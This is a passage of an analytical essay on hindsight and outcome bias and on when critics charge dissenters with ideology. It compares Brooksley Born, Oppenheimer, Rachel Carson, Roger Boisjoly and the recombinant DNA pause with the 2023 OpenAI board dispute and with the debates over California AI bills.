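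Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 people, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one failure, described in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure's result is reported in almost the same words, so the two may describe the same data. The bias is probably real, but its size in this kind of task is uncertain.

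People can show outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out, even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the man lived and −0.05 when told that he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good. Seven of the eight students who were asked afterwards whether outcomes should count said they should not, but those seven had shown the bias too.

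Baron and Hershey also tested whether luck affects whom people trust. In one of their five experiments, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose gambles for them. They then learned that the classmate had either won or lost two draws from decks of cards. Of those who changed their minds after wins, 18 became more willing and one became less willing. After losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing.

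A much larger replication of the heart case came from Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They recruited 692 people online and showed each of them only one version, so that nobody could compare a success with a failure:

| Who decided | Average rating if the patient lived | Average rating if he died | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
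| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large. The gap also appeared among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count, but they were a small minority. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, so by their own standards they were not making a mistake. Researchers have also disagreed about whether judging by outcomes is a mistake. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, argued that psychologists could study the practice without first deciding whether it is a bias.

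None of these experiments involved a decision that opponents had overturned, which is the clearest way the OpenAI board failed. They do show that people can hold a bad result against a decision-maker even when they learn nothing new about the decision from it.

### How much a defeat should change one's mind

Baron and Hershey thought that outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. Their students knew everything the physician knew, so they could learn nothing more about the physician's reasoning from the patient's death. But outsiders usually know less than the person who decided, so they can fairly treat a bad result as a clue that the decision was poor. The public was in this position with OpenAI's board in November 2023.

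Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a failure should count against an attempt. Suppose that people make 200 attempts to check powerful organizations, and that the evidence at the time justified 100 of them. If 80 of the justified attempts and 90 of the unjustified ones fail, then 80 of the 170 failed attempts, or 47 percent, were justified. Someone who started at even odds that an attempt was justified should therefore become only slightly more doubtful after learning that it failed.

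Now suppose that only 30 of the well-founded attempts fail, while 90 of the unfounded ones still do. Only 25 percent of the 120 failures were then well founded, so failure is substantial evidence that an attempt was unfounded.

| Well-founded attempts that fail | Unfounded attempts that fail | Chance that a failed attempt was well founded | Chance that a successful attempt was well founded |
|---|---|---|---|
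| 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| 30% | 90% | 25% | 88% |

The middle row shows an extreme case in which every unfounded attempt fails. Even then, a failure lowers the probability that the attempt was well founded only to 44 percent, because so many well-founded attempts fail too. Failure can be strong evidence against an intervention only where well-founded interventions usually succeed.

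Well-founded interventions are most likely to succeed where the people deciding see the evidence and have nothing to gain from the answer, as in a well-run court. Neither condition held when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023. The staff and Microsoft, who did most to reverse the firing, had not seen the memo and had a great deal of money at stake. They would probably have fought a well-founded firing nearly as hard as an unfounded one.

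In general, failure seems to be some evidence that an intervention was unfounded, because a board with good evidence can show it to people and win some of them over. A board that won't explain itself also probably has little to show. But OpenAI's directors kept quiet even though they had Sutskever's memo, so their silence was a poor guide to how much evidence they had.

### Brooksley Born and the derivatives market

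A defeat in finance shows how the verdict on an intervention can change when the outcome changes. In 1998 Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator of derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. A company with a variable-rate loan can use one to swap its changing payments for fixed ones. If it does this on an exchange, a clearing house bears the risk that the other side will not pay, but in a private deal, known as an over-the-counter derivative, the company bears that risk itself.

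The CFTC had exempted many of these private contracts from most of its rules in 1993. By mid-1997 the main types had a face value of $28.7 trillion, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994, though their market value was about $860 billion. On 7 May 1998 the agency issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (CFTC, 1998), a "concept release" asking the public whether the exemptions still made sense. It raised questions about capital, clearing, record-keeping, sales practices and other matters, but proposed no rules. The agency wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and was open to loosening its restrictions. Any new restrictions would need another round of public comment.

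The same day, Treasury secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt objected in a joint statement issued through the U.S. Treasury (1998). They had "grave concerns about this action and its possible consequences" and seriously questioned the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction. A month later they sent Congress a bill that would temporarily bar the agency from making new rules on these contracts. According to an internal White House email quoted in POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, the ban would last until after the 2000 fiscal year.

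Larry Summers, who was then Rubin's deputy and much later joined OpenAI's board when Altman returned, explained the objections to a Senate committee in July. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, he accepted that the release had raised "legitimate questions". He mainly objected that it implied many private swaps were legally futures. The CFTC had no power to exempt futures based on certain securities from the requirement to trade on an exchange, so some existing contracts might turn out to be illegal and unenforceable. He also warned that business was starting to move abroad, though most of his examples were things firms had "reportedly" done. He saw no clear evidence that more regulation was needed, since the parties were mostly large institutions "eminently capable of protecting themselves from fraud and counterparty insolvencies".

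In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998), Born answered that her agency's review of its own five-year-old rules was not an emergency, and that the bill would stop the agency from acting if a real one came. She cited a government report on 360 losses by users of derivatives, 58 percent of which reportedly involved concerns about how dealers had sold the derivatives. But she had already promised in a letter to propose no new rules until Congress reconvened the next year.

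In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge positions in derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. A few weeks later Congress barred the CFTC from making rules on private swaps until the end of March 1999, even though the near-collapse might have been expected to help Born. The leaders of two congressional committees asked the President's Working Group, made up of the heads of the main financial agencies, to study the matter. Born left office in June 1999. The group favoured excluding most private financial derivatives from the CFTC's control, unanimously according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000. Congress excluded them in December 2000 through the Commodity Futures Modernization Act.

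Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt announced their opposition to Born's position before the public could answer any of the agency's questions. An observer in 2000 could have said that every relevant authority had considered her position and rejected it, but her defeat is very weak evidence of what the answers would have shown.

### After the financial crisis

In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly went bankrupt. It had sold credit default swaps, private derivatives that work like insurance against a borrower's default, on mortgage-backed securities. When the securities fell in value, AIG couldn't meet its buyers' demands for collateral, and the US government lent it an initial $85 billion. Many of those buyers were the kind of large institutions that Summers had thought could protect themselves.

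Opinion of Born changed quickly. In 2009 she received a Profile in Courage Award from the John F. Kennedy Library Foundation, and Levitt said he could have done much better in 1998. Bill Clinton, who had signed the 2000 Act, said in 2010 that he had been wrong to accept the advice against regulating derivatives. That year Congress gave the CFTC authority over most of the swaps market. In 2011 Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Four of the ten commissioners dissented, and Born was one of the six who endorsed that conclusion, so it was not an independent verdict on her.

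This time critics accused the winners of ideology. At a hearing in October 2008, Representative Henry Waxman asked Greenspan whether his ideology had pushed him into decisions he now regretted. Greenspan replied that everyone has an ideology, meaning a framework for dealing with reality, and that he had found a flaw in his own. He had trusted banks to protect their shareholders out of self-interest.

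The charge of ideology against Greenspan had better support than most, because he had said openly for decades that he believed in free markets and admitted that this belief had misled him. But his ideology doesn't easily explain why Rubin and Levitt also signed the statement against Born. Rubin wrote in his 2003 memoir that derivatives had worried him while he was at the Treasury, and Levitt was known for protecting small investors. Similarly, Adam D'Angelo voted to remove Altman although he had no documented tie to effective altruism.

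The crisis also makes Born's testimony look more like a prediction than it was. Someone reading it now will notice the line about possible effects on the whole financial system and pass over the longer discussion of dealers who misled their customers. Fischhoff's students did something similar with the British officers. Born took her most striking warning from Greenspan, who had said on the day of the concept release that nobody would know "how vulnerable that whole structure is until we have it really tested".

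*Vindication* requires two things: the feared harm was real, and the intervention would have reduced it. The crisis established the first, at least in part. There are several reasons to doubt the second:

- The release only asked questions, and any rules would have taken years to write and defend in court.
- Credit default swaps were a small part of the market in 1998, and Summers listed credit derivatives among the contracts that the CFTC might have no power to exempt. The agency might have had to choose between treating them as illegal and leaving them alone.
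- AIG's swaps on mortgage securities were too specialized to go easily through a clearing house.
- AIG already had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which failed to stop it.
- Bad mortgages and banks' dependence on short-term borrowing would have caused enormous losses under any derivatives rules. Peter Wallison, one of the dissenting commissioners, blamed government housing policy above all.

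But the release also covered capital and reporting. A rule requiring sellers of swaps to hold capital against them could have limited how many AIG sold, and a reporting rule could have let regulators see how much risk it was carrying. Born's rules might have made the crisis somewhat less severe, but they probably wouldn't have prevented it.

Brooksley Born's decision looks better when judged by what she knew in 1998. The market had more than doubled in a few years, the rules were five years old, and she was asking for information. The legal risk that Summers described was real and might have justified a more careful release or a promise to protect existing contracts, but it was a weaker reason for stopping the agency from making rules at all. That judgment would be the same if the 2008 crisis had never happened.

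### The recombinant DNA pause

By contrast, biologists in the 1970s intervened successfully, and the disaster never came. Early in the decade Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an experiment with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. He planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, so other scientists were alarmed, and Berg postponed the experiment.

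In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria. The signers included James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen, an inventor of the new technique. They wrote that the danger was only potential. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause.

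About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. Some experiments would have to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and a few of the most dangerous would still have to wait. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

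Some of the signers soon thought they had gone too far. Watson argued at Asilomar for ending the pause, and in 1978 he published an essay called "Trying to Bury Asilomar". Cohen complained in 1977 that people had begun to treat speculative dangers as real. But Berg kept defending the pause. He accepted that decades of experiments had produced no known harm to public health, but thought the scientists' caution had won the public's trust.

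The safety record can't show that the pause was a mistake in 1974. Nobody knew then whether bacteria carrying a tumour virus could infect people, and the pause delayed a narrow set of experiments for about seven months. The critics have a better case against the rules that followed, which stayed strict for some time after reassuring evidence began to come in. Watson objected before most of that evidence existed, so his objection wasn't just hindsight.

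### Why a prevented harm leaves no trace

A precaution that works produces the same result as one that nobody needed:

| | The danger was real | There was no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution adopted, and it works | No disaster | No disaster |
| Precaution defeated | Disaster, perhaps years later | No disaster |

Even imperfect precautions make it hard to tell from a lack of outbreaks whether the danger was real. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a type of experiment is dangerous. If it is, the chance of an outbreak within ten years is 20 percent without precautions and 2 percent with them. Ten years without an outbreak would lower the probability of danger from 50 to 44 percent if no precautions were taken, but only to 49.5 percent if they were.

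People who prevent a harm are in an awkward position because nobody can identify who would have fallen ill, while the researchers who lost time know who they are. Hindsight bias can make this worse, because once nothing has happened, it may seem obvious that nothing was going to. Born's reputation recovered because she lost and a crisis followed. If she had won and her rules had prevented part of the crisis, critics could have cited the calm as proof that the rules were unnecessary.

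Evidence from elsewhere can sometimes show whether an intervention prevented a harm or the harm was never coming. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. American records alone could not have shown what her refusal achieved, but records from countries that had approved the drug showed what would probably have happened without it. About 10,000 children in those countries were born with severe defects, compared with a small number in the United States, where the manufacturer had handed out samples.

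With recombinant DNA, the evidence pointed the other way. When NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, and the number of experiments grew enormously without any known outbreak. That is good evidence that the ordinary experiments were safe, but weaker evidence about the few that the signers feared most, because laboratories continued to do those under stricter controls.

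## Whether the charge of ideology comes before or after failure

If people accuse dissenters of ideology because the dissenters lost, the accusation should come after the defeat. At OpenAI it came earlier, while the board was still holding out. Three older cases left good records of who said what and when. J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against building the hydrogen bomb and lost. Rachel Carson campaigned against careless use of pesticides and largely won. Roger Boisjoly tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and lost.

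### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called "the super". An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb's explosion to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose atoms fuse and release far more energy. Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, chaired the advisers.

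The General Advisory Committee (1949) answered on 30 October. All eight members at the meeting opposed an all-out effort, though they thought it had a better than even chance of producing a bomb within five years. They were most troubled that the weapon's power had no upper limit. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger explosion, so one bomb could devastate hundreds of square miles, and using it would kill huge numbers of civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it "should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge with it not to build the weapon.

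The advisers stated these moral beliefs openly, but in the same report they asked for studies on making more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. The physicist Herbert York pointed out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the super was the only type of nuclear weapon they opposed.

President Harry Truman said on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in November 1952.

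When the government cleared Oppenheimer for secret work in 1947, it already knew most of the facts that critics later used against him. The FBI had opened a file on him in March 1941, according to the timeline in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He had regularly given money to the Communist Party to help the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War, and his wife and brother had been party members. In the early 1950s his opponents began to treat his advice about the bomb as a product of those ties.

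William Borden, who ran the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, first read Oppenheimer's file in November 1950. He later had someone compile a history of the hydrogen bomb programme that named Oppenheimer as a primary cause of delay. In May 1953, an anonymous article in Fortune publicly accused Oppenheimer of leading a secret group of physicists called ZORC, a name made from the initials of four of them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *ZORC Conspiracy* (2016) identifies the writer as Charles Murphy, an Air Force reserve officer, who worked on the article with Lewis Strauss, a former Atomic Energy Commission member who had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb. An Air Force witness repeated the ZORC story at Oppenheimer's hearing, though he had admitted to the FBI that he was "somewhat confused concerning this matter".

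That November, Borden told the head of the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent (*William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*, 1953). He counted Oppenheimer's resistance to the hydrogen bomb as evidence, but also suggested that Oppenheimer might have specialized in atomic weapons on Soviet instructions. By that reasoning, both supporting and opposing a bomb could count against him. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of the facts but still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat.

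The government suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December. In *Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer* (1953), the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, described Oppenheimer's Communist friends, relatives and donations at length before turning to the hydrogen bomb. He alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb partly "on moral grounds", had slowed its development, and had departed from his "proper role as an adviser" by circulating the committee's views at Los Alamos to turn senior staff there against the project.

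The charge therefore came more than three years after the defeat, but the defeat probably didn't cause it. Oppenheimer's accusers complained that he had been too effective. Borden blamed him for holding up the bomb from 1946 to 1950, and Nichols blamed him for slowing it down after that. He was also still influential. His support for small battlefield weapons and air defence had annoyed Air Force officials who wanted to rely on long-range bombers, and in early 1953 his call for more openness about the arms race impressed President Eisenhower. Strauss, whom Eisenhower made chairman of the AEC that summer, said he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme. Their quarrel was partly personal, because Oppenheimer had humiliated Strauss at a congressional hearing in May 1949, five months before the committee's report.

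### The 1954 votes and the 2022 annulment

A three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray heard the case in April and May 1954 and voted 2 to 1 against restoring the clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners then voted 4 to 1 the same way. The commission published the majority's reasons on 29 June (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Murray (1954) agreed with the result but not the reasoning, and Smyth (1954) dissented.

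| Who voted | Clearance | View of the hydrogen bomb advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan, hearing board | Deny | It harmed security, whatever the motive |
| Evans, hearing board | Restore | No evidence that he hindered the bomb |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell, commissioners | Deny | Not important; his character and associations decided the case |
| Murray, commissioner | Deny | Mistaken, but no reason to deny clearance; his associations made him disloyal |
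| Smyth, commissioner | Restore | The evidence did not support the allegations |

Gray and Morgan accepted that Oppenheimer was loyal. But in passages quoted in Time's *The Atom*, they worried that he "may have departed his role as scientific adviser" and that his convictions were "not necessarily a reflection of technical judgment". Critics of OpenAI's directors made a very similar charge of ideological overreach, but Gray and Morgan reached their view after hearing roughly forty witnesses.

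The board also had a fair complaint about Oppenheimer's honesty. He told them he had opposed only a "crash program" in 1949. But in the cross-examination printed in Time's *National Affairs*, a lawyer asked whether the words "never be produced" opposed only a crash program, and Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program." Time reported that the board concluded he had not been entirely candid.

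The three commissioners in the majority wrote that they had attached no importance to Oppenheimer's 1949 opinions. They relied mainly on his continued contact with a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviets, and on lies he admitted telling a security officer about that approach in 1943. But one of their six examples of dishonesty came from the 1949 meeting. Glenn Seaborg, the absent ninth member, had written a letter beforehand saying he could not conclude that the country should not build the bomb, and Oppenheimer left this out of his report. Smyth could not see what Oppenheimer would have gained by hiding a letter that he later handed over in his own files.

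Murray warned against creating a "crime of opinion". He also wrote that events had proved wrong Oppenheimer's technical and political reasons for opposing an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. That judgment was partly hindsight. The advisers had thought in 1949 that such an effort would probably work, and nobody could know by 1954 whether it had made the country safer.

The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Oppenheimer lost at the hearing because he had made powerful enemies and was an inconsistent witness. Wellerstein (2012), in *Edward Teller on “Loyalty” (1948)*, calls Oppenheimer himself the most damaging witness. Both explanations fit the record better than the view that the outcome was simply a reaction to his defeat in 1950.

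In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision, citing a "flawed process" that broke the AEC's own rules (Granholm, 2022, *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*). She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer deserved a clearance, so the annulment is not evidence of whether his advice was good.

York thought the advice was basically right. He estimated that if the United States had held back and then reacted slowly, it would at worst have tested a large hydrogen bomb in April 1956. The American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb* dates the first full-fledged Soviet bomb to 1955, so the Americans would have been months behind, with a large stock of atomic bombs to deter an attack. But the advisers had doubted that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and the Soviets built one in six years.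 The essay in The New York Review of Books found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated, which makes it less likely that American restraint would have stopped them. No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, and whether the advisers were right is still an open question.

### Carson and DDT

In June 1962 The New Yorker began serializing *Silent Spring*, a book by Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and former government scientist. She argued that people were spraying DDT and similar insecticides far too freely, that the chemicals built up in food chains and killed birds and fish, and that they might cause cancer. But she also wrote, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used."

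The charge of ideology came almost at once. A reader told the magazine that Carson's remarks about manufacturers probably reflected "her Communist sympathies". On 2 August, eight weeks before the book came out, a lawyer for Velsicol, which made two of the insecticides she criticized, wrote to her publisher to warn of "sinister influences" trying to cut Western food production to the level of the Communist countries. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at the manufacturer American Cyanamid, later called her "a fanatic defender of the cult of the balance of nature".

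Rachel Carson's critics attributed *Silent Spring* to the Communist movement before anyone knew whether her campaign would succeed. Nobody has produced evidence that she had Communist ties. President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her in May 1963, the year before she died.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses of DDT in June 1972. Its administrator, William Ruckelshaus, overruled a hearing examiner who had spent seven months on the evidence and thought the main uses should continue. This gave critics some reason to suspect that the decision was political. But American use had already fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, partly because insects had become resistant.

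A different charge became popular decades after the DDT ban. In the 2000s the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which later blamed effective altruism for the trouble at OpenAI, claimed on a website it ran that millions of people suffered from malaria "because one person sounded a false alarm". A character in Michael Crichton's 2004 novel *State of Fear* says that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler.

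This claim is wrong about the American ban. Ruckelshaus exempted public health uses and let manufacturers keep exporting DDT. The World Health Organization had already given up its campaign to eradicate malaria in 1969, three years before the ban, partly because mosquitoes were becoming resistant. DDT kills the vulnerable mosquitoes and leaves the resistant ones to breed, and heavy spraying on farms speeds this up. Carson herself had reported that the number of resistant species of malaria mosquito rose from 5 in 1956 to 28 in 1960. Limiting DDT on crops may even have helped keep it effective against malaria.

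Critics often cite Sri Lanka, where spraying DDT helped cut malaria from nearly three million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The government stopped spraying the next year because it thought malaria was almost eliminated, and cases passed half a million in 1969. When it resumed spraying, mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, and it switched to another insecticide in the 1970s. The relapse is good evidence that DDT had saved lives, but environmentalists did not cause it.

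South Africa is a better example for the critics. It replaced DDT with other insecticides in 1996, partly for environmental reasons. A mosquito resistant to the replacements came back, and recorded cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The country then returned to DDT and cases fell sharply, though it introduced better drugs at about the same time. In the late 1990s, some environmental groups also pressed for a worldwide end to DDT, but governments later agreed on a treaty that allows it for disease control. Such pressure probably led to some deaths. But the people responsible acted more than thirty years after *Silent Spring*, and Carson had not asked for what they did.

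Her warning about wildlife has held up well. DDT thinned the eggshells of birds of prey. The ban and other protections helped the number of bald eagle pairs in the United States outside Alaska rise from fewer than 500 in 1963 to nearly 10,000 in 2007. The evidence that DDT causes cancer in people is weaker.

### Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the rockets' sections against hot gas. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so a cold ring can leave a gap. After a January 1985 launch with the rings at 53°F, Boisjoly found soot that had blown past a seal. In July he warned his managers in a memo that a failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

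On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast in Florida, Boisjoly and his colleagues told NASA by telephone not to launch with the rings below 53°F. NASA's managers objected strongly. The evidence looked mixed because gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify the risk. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then approved the launch without polling the engineers. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

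The engineers had a stronger case than they presented. They had focused on flights with damaged seals and paid too little attention to the undamaged ones, nearly all of which had been warm. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the data available before the launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F.

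Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and told it what had happened on the call. Thiokol then cut him off from NASA and from real influence over the redesign of the joint. Colleagues shunned him as disloyal because he had put their jobs at risk by talking to outsiders. He recalled one threatening to leave his own children on Boisjoly's doorstep if the company went under. Boisjoly soon stopped working there. There is no sign that his colleagues accused him of acting on an ideology.

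One reason may be that the disaster came about twelve hours after managers overruled him, leaving his opponents no time to explain away his warning. He also belonged to no movement, worked on the part in question, and wanted the shuttle to fly once it was warm enough. Being right didn't protect him, though, because his colleagues were angry about what he had told investigators, not about his warning.

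### Seven cases compared

The table leaves out the disputes at the University of Virginia and Market Basket, which were not about safety. It includes SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

| Case | Did the intervention succeed? | When critics charged ideology | Form of the charge or main criticism | Vindication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer, 1949 | No | 1953, three years after he lost | Communist sympathies, a plot by scientists | Disputed |
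| Carson, 1962 | Yes | Before her book came out, and again long after the ban | Communism and a nature cult, later malaria deaths | Strong on wildlife, weaker on cancer |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Yes | No prominent charge | Speculative fears | No; the feared disaster never came |
| Boisjoly, 1986 | No | No known charge | Disloyalty | The next morning |
| Born, 1998 | No | No prominent charge | Exceeding her agency's powers, unsettling markets | Partial, after 2008 |
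| OpenAI board, 2023 | No | Within three days, before Altman returned | Effective altruism | Open; witnesses supported the complaint about candour |
| SB 1047, 2024 | No | Before the veto | Effective altruism, "doomers" | Open |

Critics made the charge of ideology in four of the seven cases, and in three of those they began before the result was known. Carson faced the charge even though her campaign succeeded, so failure isn't necessary for it. Failure isn't sufficient either, because Boisjoly and Brooksley Born both lost without being accused of ideology. Outcome bias can't explain how the charge began at OpenAI or in Carson's case, because there was no outcome yet.

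The dates suggest that people usually make the charge of ideology before there is a defeat to explain, either to win a dispute or because they sincerely saw their opponents as ideological from the start, though this does not make the early charges unfair.

Failure may still affect how long the charge lasts. Talk of Carson's supposed Communism mostly faded after she won, and her later critics made a different complaint. The finding against Oppenheimer, who lost, stood for 68 years.

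Another possible explanation is that people attract the charge when they argue in broad moral terms that other people's whole line of work endangers the public. Oppenheimer and Carson did this, and many supporters of AI regulation do too. By contrast, Born asked technical questions about contracts, Boisjoly objected to one launch, and the biologists were restricting their own experiments. The OpenAI board fits less well because its complaint was about candour, although the company's mission was to protect humanity. This is a guess, based on only seven cases and a pattern noticed after looking at them.

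### The cases nobody remembers

Boisjoly is famous because Challenger exploded. The statisticians estimated that the shuttle could have had as much as an 87 percent chance of getting through the launch without that failure. If it had, a few people at Thiokol might have remembered him as the engineer who nearly delayed a launch for nothing, though his warning would have been just as well founded.

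Suppose managers overrule 400 warnings. One hundred are as well founded as Boisjoly's, each with a 13 percent chance of disaster, and the other 300 are baseless. On average, 13 disasters follow. If the public hears only about those 13, it will conclude that overruled dissenters are always right, even though three quarters of the warnings were baseless.

So a list of famous dissenters is poor evidence that today's AI critics will turn out to be right. Dissenters who were wrong usually become famous only if they did a lot of harm, like Andrew Wakefield, the British doctor who linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism in 1998. People rarely remember a warning that was wrong and did little damage, or one that was right about a risk that happened not to come true.

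Selection probably distorts the column on vindication more than the one on dates, because a later disaster cannot change when critics first called someone a Communist. Selection can still affect the dates indirectly. Historians have searched the letters of Carson's opponents because she became important, but nobody has done the same for a biologist whose warning about another pesticide had no effect. If critics called that biologist a Communist too, the letter may be lost, and the charge would look rarer among people who failed than it was.

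A fairer test would start with a list of objections made before anyone knew the results, such as every formal dissent by a drug regulator's reviewers over ten years. Researchers could record what critics said about each reviewer at the time before checking which drugs turned out to be dangerous.

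## The charge of ideology in disputes over AI law

Disputes over AI law avoid part of the problem with famous dissenters, because critics made the same charge of ideology against several attempts that ended differently. California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on the same subject. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. The critics also changed. In 2023 they were mostly academics and journalists who wanted stricter rules for AI companies. In 2024 they were mostly investors and writers who wanted fewer rules, and by 2026 they included senior members of the Trump administration.

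### The pause letter and the fellows in Washington

The earliest of these attempts was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading company paused.

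Some of the letter's sharpest critics were researchers whose work it cited. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the first paper it cites, complained that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute). Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* connects that narrative to longtermism. The philosopher Émile Torres told the magazine that longtermists had "hyped-up AGI as this messianic thing" and then became frightened when companies tried to build it. Emily Bender, a co-author of Mitchell's, also wanted regulation, but of harms already happening, such as the concentration of power and the reproduction of systems of oppression.

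Longtermism did influence the signatories, but the critics exaggerated its importance. The signatories asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans. Torres objected that they said nothing about social justice, and they did leave out the poorly paid workers in Kenya who had screened content for OpenAI. But they raised propaganda and job losses before nonhuman minds, and they proposed audits and legal liability, which many of the critics could have supported. In her best objection, which didn't depend on anyone's philosophy, Mitchell pointed out that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

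Journalists also made mistakes about who was behind the letter. Reuters corrected its story to say that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, not the primary one. Popular Science listed the investor Peter Thiel among longtermism's champions, which is hard to reconcile with his warning to Sam Altman that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, made a milder criticism in a September 2025 position paper. It took long-term risks seriously but thought superintelligence was getting too much attention.

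Meanwhile, reporters had begun to cover the movement's funding in Washington. In October 2023, a month before the OpenAI board acted, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the findings. Each of the three senators leading the Senate's work on AI law under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is about the Horizon Institute, which started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

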